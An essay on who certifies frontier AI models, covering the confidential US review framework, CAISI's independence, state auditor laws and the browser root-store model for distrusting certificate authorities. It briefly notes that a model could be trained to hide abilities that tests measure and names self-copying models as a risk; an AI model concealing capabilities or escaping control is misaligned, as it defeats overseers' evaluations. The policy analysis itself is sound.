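The agencies had until August 1, 2026, to design the voluntary framework, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). The administration kept the result confidential. On September 9, a coalition of 28 groups, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, wrote to Trump asking him to release it. The signatories ranged from the progressive Center for American Progress to Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group that campaigns for smaller government.

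They argued that early access to the most powerful models brings the power to deny or restrict everyone else's access. They also warned that if only the largest companies know the rules, smaller and open-source developers will be at a disadvantage and the largest companies may shape the rules. They added that Congress cannot sensibly write a law on frontier AI without knowing what the executive branch is already doing.

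Defenders of secrecy have a good argument for withholding the test questions. A developer who knew them could train a model to hide the abilities they measure, and an attacker could read them as a list of what the government fears. The coalition accepted that the government might withhold some portions, but asked for the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. Schools publish a syllabus but keep the exam questions secret, and China does something similar with its pass marks.

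The White House could also reply that it never meant the review to inform the public. According to Newsday (2026), it described the order as a way to secure critical infrastructure and strengthen the government's own cyber defenses, and denied that it was "conducting oversight of all new models". That would be a fair reply, but it means the review cannot serve as a trust anchor for anyone outside the government. A bank told that a model had been reviewed would not know what the agencies had tested or what would have counted as failing.

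ABC News reports that CAISI has also stopped publishing its research, and that members of Congress began asking why in August.

### How independent a federal agency can be

CAISI has also moved closer to the president. In October 2026 the administration planned to transfer three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Two former officials later told the Associated Press about a looser arrangement, in which the White House had asked the center's leaders to report to it informally. The administration has also renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence,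 apparently because of an order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" throughout the executive branch.

Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think the move could bring the center more influence and money. The usual American remedy for political interference has been an independent commission, whose members the president could not fire over a disagreement, but the Supreme Court largely ruled out that option on June 29, 2026.

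*Slaughter* concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. By statute, the president could remove its five commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump fired two of them in March 2025 without alleging any of these. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that this protection from removal violates the separation of powers, because the FTC exercises executive power and the president must control those who do. The majority pointed to the FTC's powers to write binding rules, to investigate companies and judge cases in-house, and to sue in federal court.

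The Court also overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had been the legal basis for independent commissions. It kept only the observation that an agency which "exercises no part of the executive power" may fall outside the president's removal power. It declined to say where executive power ends, and it left open the status of the Federal Reserve and specialized courts such as the Tax Court. It also noted an earlier case that distinguished the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which can help Congress do its own work.

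The ruling doesn't weaken CAISI, because its director had no such protection. The House draft would add none, and would have the Commerce secretary appoint the director with no fixed term. But the ruling limits the alternatives Congress could create. An evaluator that only tested models and reported to Congress might still be independent of the president, though no court has decided this. If the same body also licensed verifiers and wrote binding audit rules, as CAISI would under the draft, the president could very probably fire its head at will. American law now makes it hard to give one body both independence from the president and authority over developers.

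The effect may reach below the director. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told the ABA Journal that the opinion's language is "exceptionally broad" and could extend to ordinary federal employees, although other precedents protect them. An evaluator who could be fired over an inconvenient result would have a reason to avoid finding one. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute raised another concern about the NSA's role, that an administration might use its discretion against a developer it dislikes.

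Roberts replies for the majority that commissioners whom the president cannot fire often become more subservient to Congress rather than independent, and that voters then cannot tell whom to hold responsible. This is a serious argument for putting the root holder under political control, but it depends on voters being able to see what the agency decided. They mostly can't, because the framework is confidential and CAISI is no longer publishing.

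The other two governments do not offer much more political independence. The AI Office is part of the European Commission. The Commission is formally independent of national governments, but the European Parliament can dismiss it as a whole. China's Cyberspace Administration is also an office of the Communist Party.

### Pay and pace

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. If one qualified evaluator costs $400,000 a year, including benefits and computing time, that would pay for 25 people to keep up with every major developer. Leadership turnover has made matters worse. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and the head of NIST has since done both jobs. The order of June 2 called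 for more cyber hiring through the US Tech Force, a recruitment program that had brought in just 10 people by late May.

Money could fix part of this. In June, the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would put CAISI into law and authorize $20 million a year. Obernolte, its sponsor, called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment until the cost was clearer, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The House of Representatives draft does provide $100 million a year. It would also let CAISI set pay outside the usual civil service scales, up to the vice president's salary, and lift a cap of 15 on the technical experts NIST can hire under a special authority. Leading AI companies can still offer far more, so CAISI would depend on people who want to do public work for a few years.

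The same draft would make that harder by ending the center's legal mandate after three years unless Congress renewed it. Developers would not need their first audit until a year after the law passed, which leaves two years of audits before the mandate lapses. A short mandate has some merit in a field that changes this fast, but it is a poor basis for recruiting.

The draft also weakens the claim that a state does not depend on fees. CAISI could charge verifiers and large developers enough to recover its costs, and spend the money without a further vote in Congress. These fees are less corrupting than an auditor's, because a developer that dislikes CAISI's decisions cannot go to another licensor, but they would still make CAISI's budget depend partly on a few companies.

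Speed is a separate problem, because thirty days is a short time to test a model whose abilities are unknown but may seem long to a developer racing its competitors. A state that cannot hire enough evaluators to keep up could leave the audits to private firms that pay market salaries. It would then need only enough experts of its own to judge the auditors' work.

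## The case for licensed independent verifiers

Licensing lets a state leave AI testing to private firms while controlling which firms may test, which makes the state, as licensor, the root holder.

### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), by Jack Clark and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, applied this idea to AI. Clark worked at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies that such verifiers would examine.

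In Clark and Hadfield's model, the government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a ceiling on accidents per million miles for self-driving cars. It then licenses several private regulators, either companies or nonprofits, which sell their services to AI developers. Each private regulator writes its own detailed rules, monitors its clients and penalizes violations, while the government checks whether the regulator's clients are meeting the outcomes. Private regulators would compete for clients, but not on how far they achieve the public goals, because the government has fixed those.

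A private regulator that invents a cheaper or less intrusive test wins business, whereas a ministry gains little from inventing one. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which draws heavily on Clark and Hadfield, adds that AI agents will soon let small teams do far more regulatory work. Nobody yet knows what the best regulator would look like in those conditions, and competition is a way of finding out. Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets* (2023) argues that private regulators could also work across borders, tailoring their services to the outcomes each government requires without the governments having to agree on common rules.

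Hadfield and Clark concede that regulatory markets will not work in all circumstances, and rare disasters look like a hard case. Car accidents happen every day, so a government can soon see which regulator's clients have too many. But suppose the government wants to keep the chance of a catastrophe below 1 in 1,000 per developer per year, and a lax verifier with five clients lets it rise to 1 in 100. The chance that none of the five has a catastrophe during a five-year license is 0.99²⁵, or about 78%, so the verifier would probably have a clean record at renewal despite allowing ten times the acceptable risk. The government therefore has to judge verifiers by how they work, which requires some of the expertise it had hoped to leave to the market.

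### Fathom's verifiers and frontier auditing

Fathom, an American nonprofit, turned the idea into draft legislation. Fathom promotes independent verification organizations, private bodies that a state recognizes as competent to assess AI risks. The California Senate Rules Committee's analysis of *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the source of the bill, which became the state's law on verifiers.

According to CalMatters' history of *SB 813* (2026), an early version of the bill came close to a regulatory market. The attorney general would have designated private bodies, for three years at a time, to certify models and decertify any that stopped meeting the bodies' requirements. To apply, each body would have submitted its own plan for reducing risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that copy themselves out of their developer's control.

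*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) puts less weight on competition and more on what auditors can see. Brundage leads AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes such audits, and his coauthors include staff of Fathom and of the evaluators METR and Apollo Research. The paper recommends that auditors examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions, because a test of one model can miss all of these.

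They propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the best current practice, the auditor still relies heavily on information from the company. At the highest, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. They recommend the lowest level for all frontier developers (those with the most capable models) and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. The two upper levels are not yet feasible, so even a thorough and honest auditor could not currently promise a relying party that the developer had hidden nothing.

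Brundage and colleagues would have a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" oversee the auditors. They model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after the accounting fraud at Enron to inspect the firms that audit public companies. Governments would approve the new board's standards, but it could pay higher salaries than a ministry and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Several governments could appoint and remove its members to keep any one government from capturing it.

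Giving foreign governments seats on the board may be hard to reconcile with American law. In 2010 the Supreme Court held that Congress had shielded members of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board too strongly from presidential control. Such a board would probably have to rely on contracts, or on recognition by each country, rather than on enforcement powers from Congress.

### Who decides who may audit

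Governments and companies began adopting parts of these proposals in 2026. On September 29, President Trump signed a voluntary accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI, and with Elon Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that each company would hire an "independent external auditor" to check its internal controls, and that a committee of its board would read the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people would oversee it.

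The accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, an objection Desai (2026) raises in *Schellman CEO*. A firm might help design a developer's controls and then give a favorable opinion on them, or agree to leave the largest risks out of the audit. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would gain from a stricter definition, but without one, each company decides for itself who may audit it.

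Illinois's governor signed a law on July 6 that makes the state the first to require audits of frontier developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. From January 1, 2028, developers above the same revenue and computing thresholds as in the House draft must hire an outside auditor every year.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to have demonstrated competence, including experience working with people who have technical expertise in frontier safety. The developer chooses the auditor, and no agency checks the auditor's competence in advance. The attorney general can sue a developer that fails to get a proper audit, for up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend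 on the audit's result. The act does not expressly stop the auditor from selling consulting to the same developer, or limit how many years in a row it may audit that developer.

A developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, covering topics such as security and internal use, and the auditor reports only whether the developer has complied with it. The act does not say how much risk is acceptable, so an auditor could truthfully report full compliance with a weak framework. The auditor sees the developer's documents without redactions, but the state receives only a copy of the audit report that the developer has redacted. For the redacted material, Illinois relies on a private firm that it did not choose.

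Under SB 813, one of two laws California passed on September 9, the Government Operations Agency will designate verifiers that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. GovBuddy's copy of *SB 813* (2026) gives the agency until January 1, 2028, to write the application requirements, the criteria, and the procedures for suspending or ending a designation, but sets no date for the first designation. When writing the suspension and termination procedures, the agency must consider conflicts of interest, false statements in audit reports, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. It must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so developers will have input on the standards for their own verifiers.

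The other law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of auditors. From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or conduct an audit of compliance with California's AI rules without registering. *AB 1405* (2026, CalMatters copy) requires applicants to supply contact details, any accreditations, a short description of their services and their operating procedure. Auditors must be competent, but the law does not require the agency to test them before listing them. The agency can add professional standards later. The registry must carry a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

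California will require auditors to register, but registration proves little about their competence. It will also have a designation that proves more, but developers won't have to choose an auditor who holds it. A company could therefore satisfy both laws with a registered auditor whose expertise the state had never examined.

AB 1405 has the more detailed rules on conflicts of interest. An auditor may not review its own work, and its staff may not negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. It also may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client on the matter under review. An earlier version would have barred auditors from joining the client for a year after the audit, but the final text dropped this. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its place on the registry, after notice and a chance to fix the problem. Licensed accountants can follow their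 profession's rules instead, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them. If the large accounting firms enter this market, that board will handle much of the enforcement.

Virginia considered a true license. Under the original bill, verifiers would have applied for one from the state's information technology agency, according to Virginia Public Access Project's *HB797* (2026). The Virginia General Assembly replaced this with a study of whether such a framework is feasible in *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026). The commission's report was due on November 1, 2026. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition, which has advised legislators on these bills, expects a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study works as intended.

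At the federal level, the House draft would have CAISI license the verifiers. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) instead proposes a new federal body that would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers that opted in, and assign an auditor to each audit.

### What a developer gains from an audit

Under the early version of SB 813, if a certified model injured someone, the court would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care, and the victim would have to prove otherwise. Supporters of such a presumption can argue that it gives companies a reason to submit to a voluntary audit. But it also makes a lenient certificate more valuable, since the developer gets the same protection from an easy verifier as from a strict one.

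The final law removed the presumption. An audit that follows a recognized standard is now "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, so either side can cite it. Under SB 813, no developer has to hire a designated verifier to operate in California. A mid-2026 version, described in the California State Assembly's analysis of *SB 813*, included assessments against an "advanced safety standard", but the enacted definition covers only audits of the controls a developer needs to comply with state law.

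This gives a careless verifier less to sell, but it leaves California's designated verifiers without an obvious source of clients. The Illinois mandate could bring them some if developers decide that a California designation is good evidence of competence. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments could also require audits of the AI they buy and should decide which AI risks insurance must cover. Insurers that have to pay for accidents have a reason to ask for an audit before offering coverage.

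### The older chain of accreditation

Other industries have relied on private certifiers for decades, usually with an accreditation body overseeing them, such as UKAS in Britain or ANAB, one of several in the United States. The accreditation body examines the certifiers' procedures, watches their auditors at work, and can suspend or withdraw accreditation. It leaves the inspection of factories and software companies to the certifiers.

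The international standard ISO/IEC 17011 sets the rules for accreditation bodies. It requires them to be impartial and forbids them to offer the services they accredit. For AI, a newer standard covers the certifiers that these bodies oversee. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets out what a certifier must know and do to audit a company against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI.

In January 2025, Anthropic announced that Schellman, a certifier accredited by ANAB, had certified it under ISO/IEC 42001. A customer can check both the certification and the accreditation. The certificate covers Anthropic's management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures for assessing risk, but does not establish that any particular Claude model is safe.

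Accreditation bodies such as ANAB and UKAS evaluate one another, with no single institution above them. Those that pass sign mutual recognition arrangements, under which each treats the others' accreditations as equivalent to its own. The trust anchor is in effect the group of signatories. With a similar arrangement for AI, a developer that sells in forty countries could have one audit instead of forty. The drawback, as on the web, is that one careless member can admit a bad certifier on behalf of everyone.

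Countries differ in how much choice of accreditor they give certifiers. EU law requires each member state to name a single national accreditation body, which may not seek profit or compete with those of other member states. In the United States, several private bodies accredit certifiers and can compete for their business. A certifier looking for a lenient accreditor therefore has more options there, and lenient checking can spread from certifiers to the accreditors that oversee them.

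The EU adds a legal status on top of accreditation. A notified body is a certifier that a national authority has designated and reported to the European Commission. Under the AI Act, it must be independent of the developers it assesses and of their competitors, may not sell them consulting, and must carry liability insurance. Accreditation is optional, but it shortens the time the Commission and the other member states have to object from two months to two weeks. The national authority can suspend or withdraw a designation, and the Commission can do so itself if the authority fails to act against an incompetent body. This check on lax national authorities is stronger than the one the accreditation bodies' association has.

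However, few AI developers will need a notified body. Developers assess their own systems even for some uses that the act counts as high-risk, such as hiring. Outside certification matters mainly for some biometric systems, such as facial recognition, and for AI inside products that already need a certificate, such as many medical devices. The scheme does not cover general-purpose models.

The rules for designating notified bodies have applied since August 2025, but the duties that would bring these bodies clients start later. The Commission's proposed delay would also postpone the duties for AI inside regulated products from August 2027 to as late as August 2028.

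### The most lenient licensed verifier

The arrangements disagree about who may admit an auditor, but in nearly all of them the developer picks its auditor and pays the bill.

| Arrangement | Who decides who may audit | Who picks the auditor | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets | Government | Developer | Developer |
| White House accord | Each company | Developer | Developer |
| Illinois | Developer, subject to a competence rule | Developer | Developer |
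| California | State agency | Developer | Developer |
| House draft | CAISI | Developer | Developer |
| EU notified bodies | National authority, with a Commission check | Developer, in most cases | Developer |
| Federal clearinghouse | Clearinghouse | Clearinghouse | Pooled industry fees |

A developer that can choose its own verifier has good reason to prefer one that is cheap, quick and unlikely to fail it. If four of five licensed firms would fail a developer, it can hire the fifth. Licensing sets a minimum standard, but above that standard verifiers compete to please the companies they check, which is the reverse of what Clark and Hadfield intended.

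Illinois and California both forbid fees that depend on the result, but a verifier that gives a client a failing result may still lose next year's fee. Brundage and colleagues add that it may also lose access to the developer's future models. They would prefer to change how auditors are paid before the industry grows much larger. How much payment biases auditors should be judged on evidence from older industries.

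With so few AI developers, verifiers would find it hard not to depend financially on individual clients. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. A verifier that audited only the six companies that signed the White House accord, at equal fees, would get about 17% of its income from each, and a verifier with only two of them as clients would get half from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that verifiers could take on other kinds of work.

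The most direct remedy is to have the clearinghouse assign verifiers. A verifier would then gain nothing by pleasing a developer, because the developer could not hire it again. If the clearinghouse assigned one of the five firms at random, the bad developer's chance of passing would fall from near certainty to one in five.

The Federation of American Scientists' proposal makes joining optional, so a developer that expects a strict auditor can stay out unless a law or its customers require it to join. The federation also argues that *Slaughter* has weakened independent federal agencies, and that Congress should therefore build up private auditors under federal oversight. That would protect the auditors' individual findings better than it would protect the clearinghouse, whose head a president could probably remove as easily as CAISI's.

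Pooled fees would remove the client's control over payment even if it still chose its auditor from a list. The money could come from an industry levy, a regulator-run fund, large business customers or insurers. Insurers look especially suitable because they lose money if an audit misses a danger, but their losses stop at the policy limit. An insurer that has covered a developer for $500 million has no financial reason to care whether an accident would cost $1 billion or $100 billion. Brundage and colleagues find too little evidence to recommend any of these funding models yet.

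European law has a modest safeguard that other systems could easily copy. A developer applying to a notified body must declare that it has not submitted the same application to another, and notified bodies must tell each other about approvals they have refused. A developer can still apply first to the most lenient body, but it cannot secretly apply to one after another until one approves.

Inspecting the verifiers may help most where disasters are rare, because it can find bad audits before a disaster exposes them. An accreditor could have a second firm repeat an audit with the same access the first firm had, then compare the results. A verifier would lose its license if repeat audits regularly contradicted its approvals. The extra audits would cost money and expose a developer's secrets to more people, so the accreditor would probably repeat only a sample.

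Repeat audits can catch a verifier that skipped tests or ignored results. They work less well when two competent firms honestly disagree. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build AI evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor wants to know. It also finds little agreement on which risks matter most. A lenient verifier can therefore often present its leniency as a difference of method, and the freedom to choose methods was a main reason for having several verifiers.

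An accreditor also has to be willing to revoke licenses. The Transparency Coalition cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving Enron's books, as proof that a single fraud can destroy an auditor. But Andersen's collapse left only four large accounting firms, and regulators have had reason to hesitate before risking another collapse. The AI evaluation field is much smaller. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on evaluating frontier AI at specialist nonprofits and government institutes. They put METR's staff at 21 to 50 and Apollo Research's at 15 to 20. If only three firms can do the work and the law requires an audit every year, revoking one license could leave developers unable to comply. A bank or insurer that lost confidence in a verifier would not face that difficulty, because it could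 stop accepting the firm's reports.

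## The case for those who rely on certificates, as browser makers do

Browser makers can already refuse a certifier in this way. If they lose confidence in a certificate authority, they can drop it from their root stores, even though they neither license it nor pay it.

### Four lists and one rulebook

Google, Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft each run a root program, the team that decides which certificate authorities go into a root store. Most site owners want their site to work in every major browser, so they need an authority that is on all four lists. Any listed authority can issue a certificate for any site, but it can lose its website business if even one of the four programs rejects it. An authority therefore has to satisfy the strictest program, whereas an AI developer choosing among licensed verifiers can pick the most lenient one.

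The CA/Browser Forum's *Bylaws* set out how certificate issuers and browser makers agree on their common rulebook. A member who proposes a change needs two others to endorse it. After at least a week of discussion, members have a week to vote. To pass, a change needs at least two-thirds of the votes from certificate issuers and at least 50% plus one of the votes from browser makers. More than half of the active members must take part. Abstentions count toward that quorum but not toward either majority.

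The browser side of the CA/Browser Forum is tiny. On one ballot about the Forum's own organization, it consisted of Apple, Google and Mozilla, according to *Vote Results on Ballot FORUM-022*. Read literally, the threshold of half the votes plus one was 2.5 out of three, so each company had a veto. Google and Microsoft also run certificate authorities, but the bylaws make such a company choose one side and cast one vote.

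The Forum has no regulatory power over its members, but the root programs require authorities to follow its rules and add rules of their own. Google requires an outside auditor to examine each authority at least once a year, without gaps, from the day it generates a key until it destroys the key or Chrome drops the root. Google can also order extra audits. The authority must report every breach in public, however harmless it looks, and answer Google's questions within 14 days. It must normally give Google 30 days' notice of a sale, and Google may require it to reapply. From March 2027, every authority must also be able to issue and renew certificates automatically, which should make it easier for websites to replace them quickly.

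As a general test, Google's policy requires an authority to bring Chrome's users more value than risk. Google judges value mainly by how much real websites use the certificates, so a widely used authority starts with an advantage over a small one. Google makes these decisions "at its sole discretion."

Auditors follow either WebTrust, which comes from the accounting profession, or a European scheme from the standards body ETSI. The certificate authority chooses and pays its auditor, just as AI developers usually do. But the root programs also have public incident reports and certificate logs, where competitors and researchers can look for faults that an auditor missed.

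### A hundred minutes in October 2026

In April 2025 the Indian certificate authority eMudhra generated 24 intermediate keys. Each private key should have been a random number more than a hundred digits long, but eight were smaller than 256, and one was the number 4, according to *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone* (Markovic, 2026). Anyone who noticed could have forged a certificate for any website. eMudhra blamed a faulty script. Nobody reported the problem for almost eighteen months, until a researcher known as Wayne found it by running a check against a public database of authorities.

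Wayne's report reached Chrome's team at 18:05 UTC on October 17, 2026, according to Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026). By 19:45 Chrome had blocked the six keys that could certify websites, and Firefox followed by 22:59, as MK reports in *eMudhra certificates carried keys anyone could guess, forcing a global cleanup*. Neither browser needed an update or a restart. eMudhra revoked the certificates on October 18, Apple blocked them on October 19, and Microsoft did so on October 20.

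The affected keys belonged to eMudhra companies in the Netherlands and the United States, but the block did not need approval from India or from any court or regulator in those two countries. By contrast, California must give an AI auditor notice and a chance to fix the problem before removing the auditor from its registry. That process is fairer to the auditor, but it would have been far too slow for blocking these keys.

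Browser makers also have a reason to act that a certifier's paying customers lack. A forged certificate exposes the passwords and messages of a browser's users, who may blame the browser maker even though it does not pay for their losses. *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* (2025), a post on the certificate-security blog Unmitigated Risk, defends removing certificate authorities, arguing that a browser's own credibility suffers when an authority it vouched for lets users down.

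Chrome's list of trusted authorities is only a default. If a company wants to keep using an authority that Chrome has removed, it can install that authority's root certificate on its own computers, and Chrome will accept the authority's certificates there. So the browser maker protects people who have never heard of certificate authorities, while people who have their own reasons to trust one can still do so.

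This protection covers only browsers, though, and much other software relies on the same certificates. Ivezic (2026), in *eMudhra CA Key Failure Is a Q-Day Rehearsal for Web PKI*, warns that Linux systems, software containers and connected devices could take years to do what Chrome and Firefox did in hours. Refusing certificates quickly requires someone who maintains the list every day and can update every copy of it.

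### Removals since 2011

Browser makers have not always acted this quickly. The dates below are rough, because certificate authorities constantly make small mistakes and people can disagree about which one counts as the first.

| Authority | First relevant failure | Distrust took effect | Time between | Scale | How browser makers limited breakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar | July 2011 | August 29 to early September 2011 | About six weeks | Small, but included Dutch government sites | Brief exemption for government certificates |
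| Symantec | September 2015 | April to October 2018 | Up to three years | 42% of certificate checks in Firefox, early 2017 | Two stages, with a handover to DigiCert |
| Entrust | 2018 or earlier | November 12, 2024 | Six years or more | Over 26,000 faulty certificates in one incident | Cut-off date for new certificates |
| Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock | About 2024 | August 1, 2025 | About a year | Google gave no figure | Cut-off date for new certificates |
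| eMudhra | April 2025 | October 17 to November 17, 2026 | About 18 months | About 30,000 certificates to replace | Instant block on weak keys, cut-off date for the other root |

In July 2011 an intruder used the systems of DigiNotar, a small Dutch certificate authority, to issue more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's sites. Somebody used that certificate against people at about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the break-in that month but did not tell the public. In late August an Iranian Gmail user reported a warning from Chrome, which had a built-in list of the authorities that could certify Google's sites. Google, Mozilla and Microsoft began removing DigiNotar on August 29. Google and Mozilla at first exempted the certificates DigiNotar had issued for the Dutch government, but dropped the exemption within a week. Microsoft delayed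 its update in the Netherlands for a week at the government's request. DigiNotar went bankrupt in September.

Symantec was a far larger authority. In September 2015 Google discovered that Symantec had issued test certificates for Google's domains without permission. In March 2017 Ryan Sleevi, an engineer on Chrome, wrote that Symantec had improperly issued at least 30,000 certificates over several years. Symantec called this exaggerated and put the number at 127. Sleevi noted that Symantec's certificates accounted for 42% of certificate checks in Firefox, partly because popular sites used them.

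Google and Mozilla phased out trust in Symantec's old certificates because an overnight removal would have shown warnings to a large share of the web's visitors, who might then have learned to click through them. Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert, which took over issuance in December 2017. Chrome stopped accepting certificates from before June 2016 in April 2018, and the rest of the old certificates in October. Mozilla still postponed its last step because more than 1% of the million most popular sites had not replaced their certificates.

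Removing a small authority disrupts fewer people than removing a large one, but a small authority that goes bad is just as dangerous. In the earlier example of thirty authorities, each with a 1% chance of going bad in a year, dropping any one lowers the chance of a false certificate from 26.0% to 25.3%, whether it has ten customers or ten million. Unmitigated Risk describes how Fina, a small authority that only some root programs trusted, left a wrongly issued certificate valid for months, and warns that attackers can search the public logs for authorities with a record of such mistakes. A browser maker that weighs value against risk will remove a small authority like Fina sooner than a large one that is equally careless.

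### Cut-off dates

When Chrome stopped trusting Symantec, it eventually rejected certificates that websites had already installed. Since 2024, Chrome has usually kept accepting certificates issued before a cut-off date, so a website can switch to another authority when its certificate is due for renewal.

Chrome does not rely on the issue date that the authority writes in the certificate, because an authority could backdate it, as the Chinese authority WoSign did before browsers dropped it in 2016. It uses the earliest signed timestamp from a public log. The removal is then complete by a date that anyone can work out in advance:

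last accepted certificate expires ≤ cut-off date + maximum certificate lifetime

The cut-off for Entrust was November 11, 2024, and certificates could last at most 398 days, so Chrome could have accepted Entrust's last certificates until mid-December 2025. The cut-off for eMudhra's remaining root is November 16, 2026, and the limit will then be 200 days, so its last certificates will expire by early June 2027. Once the limit falls to 47 days in 2029, a removal will be complete within seven weeks of the cut-off.

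Entrust was the first large test of this method. According to DigiCert (2024), a competitor, Entrust had admitted to wrongly issuing more than 26,000 certificates of a type that also requires a check of the site owner's legal identity. *Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store* (Dickson, 2024) announced the removal for Google and listed nine kinds of failure, including late incident reports, rule violations that were sometimes willful, and a habit of blaming others. Google had given Entrust two chances to explain how it would improve, but decided to remove it because of a "6+ year history" of similar promises.

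Six years is a long time to tolerate an authority that could certify any site on the web. The cut-off made removal less disruptive, but Google still had to decide when a pattern of small failures justified removal. Google now seems to be deciding sooner. For Chunghwa Telecom, a Taiwanese company, and Netlock, a Hungarian one, its *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) cited behavior "observed over the past year" and set the cut-off two months after the announcement.

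A cut-off leaves older certificates working, including any forgeries among them, so it suits a careless authority better than a compromised key. In eMudhra's case, Google blocked the weak keys at once and soon removed the root above them. For the company's other root, which had no known weak keys, Google asked for more details and then set a cut-off. The Chrome Root Program explained in *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* that eMudhra's answers had not convinced it that the danger was limited to the eight weak keys. By then eMudhra had announced that it was leaving the global website certificate business.

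There was an earlier sign of trouble in May 2025, a month after eMudhra generated the weak keys, when it published revocation lists that nobody could validate. eMudhra admitted in its report on Mozilla Bugzilla that it had signed them with the wrong private key. Neither this public incident nor the annual audits led anyone to the weak keys. Refusal works quickly, but only after somebody has found a fault.

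The removal also affected people who had no say in which authority the government chose or which root Mozilla removed. Users reported to Mozilla that two Indian government websites would not load, including the one where small businesses register. Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra* page lists both reports as part of the incident.

### Who can overrule a browser maker

Root programs give nobody else the power to overrule a browser maker that stops trusting a certificate authority. Google's policy provides for no appeal to anyone outside Google. The authority can argue its case in public, as Entrust did, or apply again later. In theory it could also sue, but a lawsuit takes longer than most of its customers would wait.

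Certificate authorities rarely stay in the business after browsers remove them. After losing browsers' trust, DigiNotar went bankrupt, Symantec and Entrust sold their public certificate businesses to competitors, and eMudhra left the market. The threat of removal gives authorities a strong reason to behave well, but the severity of the consequences also makes a browser maker's mistake hard to correct.

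Google holds most of this power. In 2025 StatCounter put Chrome at around 70% of page views worldwide and Firefox at under 3%. Apple has more power than its share of page views alone would give it, because its policies prevent Chrome from using Google's root store on iPhones. Mozilla, the only one of the four that is not a technology giant, has long earned most of its revenue from Google, which pays to be Firefox's default search engine.

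Certificate issuance is concentrated too. Azevedo, Scheid and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing SSL/TLS Certificate Centralization*, collected certificates from popular websites in the European Union and in Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. Authorities based in the United States had issued 76% of the certificates in the EU group and 78% in the five-country group. Let's Encrypt issued the most in both groups, about 42%, followed by Google's own authority with about 20%.

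Google therefore competes with the authorities it can remove. Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft provide a partial check, because any of them could drop Google's authority if Chrome treated it leniently. This check is weaker against rules that burden every authority but suit Google best, since Google's authority would comply with them. Nothing in the removals above suggests that Google acted to win customers, and in most of them Mozilla or others had raised the same complaints.

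Microsoft also runs both a browser and a certificate authority. In 2025 its authority reported that it had failed to revoke faulty certificates within the required five days. A commenter on Mozilla Bugzilla's *Microsoft PKI Services* page pointed out that Entrust's removal had begun with a similar event, and that Microsoft should have found revocation easier because it controlled all the affected keys. One missed deadline does not amount to a six-year pattern like Entrust's, but the comparison will come up again if Microsoft misses more.

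Removals can also increase the concentration. Symantec's business went to DigiCert and Entrust's to Sectigo. Firmaprofesional, the Spanish authority that broke Chrome's rule on single-purpose roots, moved all its website certificates to DigiCert's platform in August 2026, when 948 of its own were still live. It had not replied to Google's requests for comments on the new rules, and it chose not to seek an exemption. Keeping up with Chrome's policy may cost an authority that small more than the business is worth.

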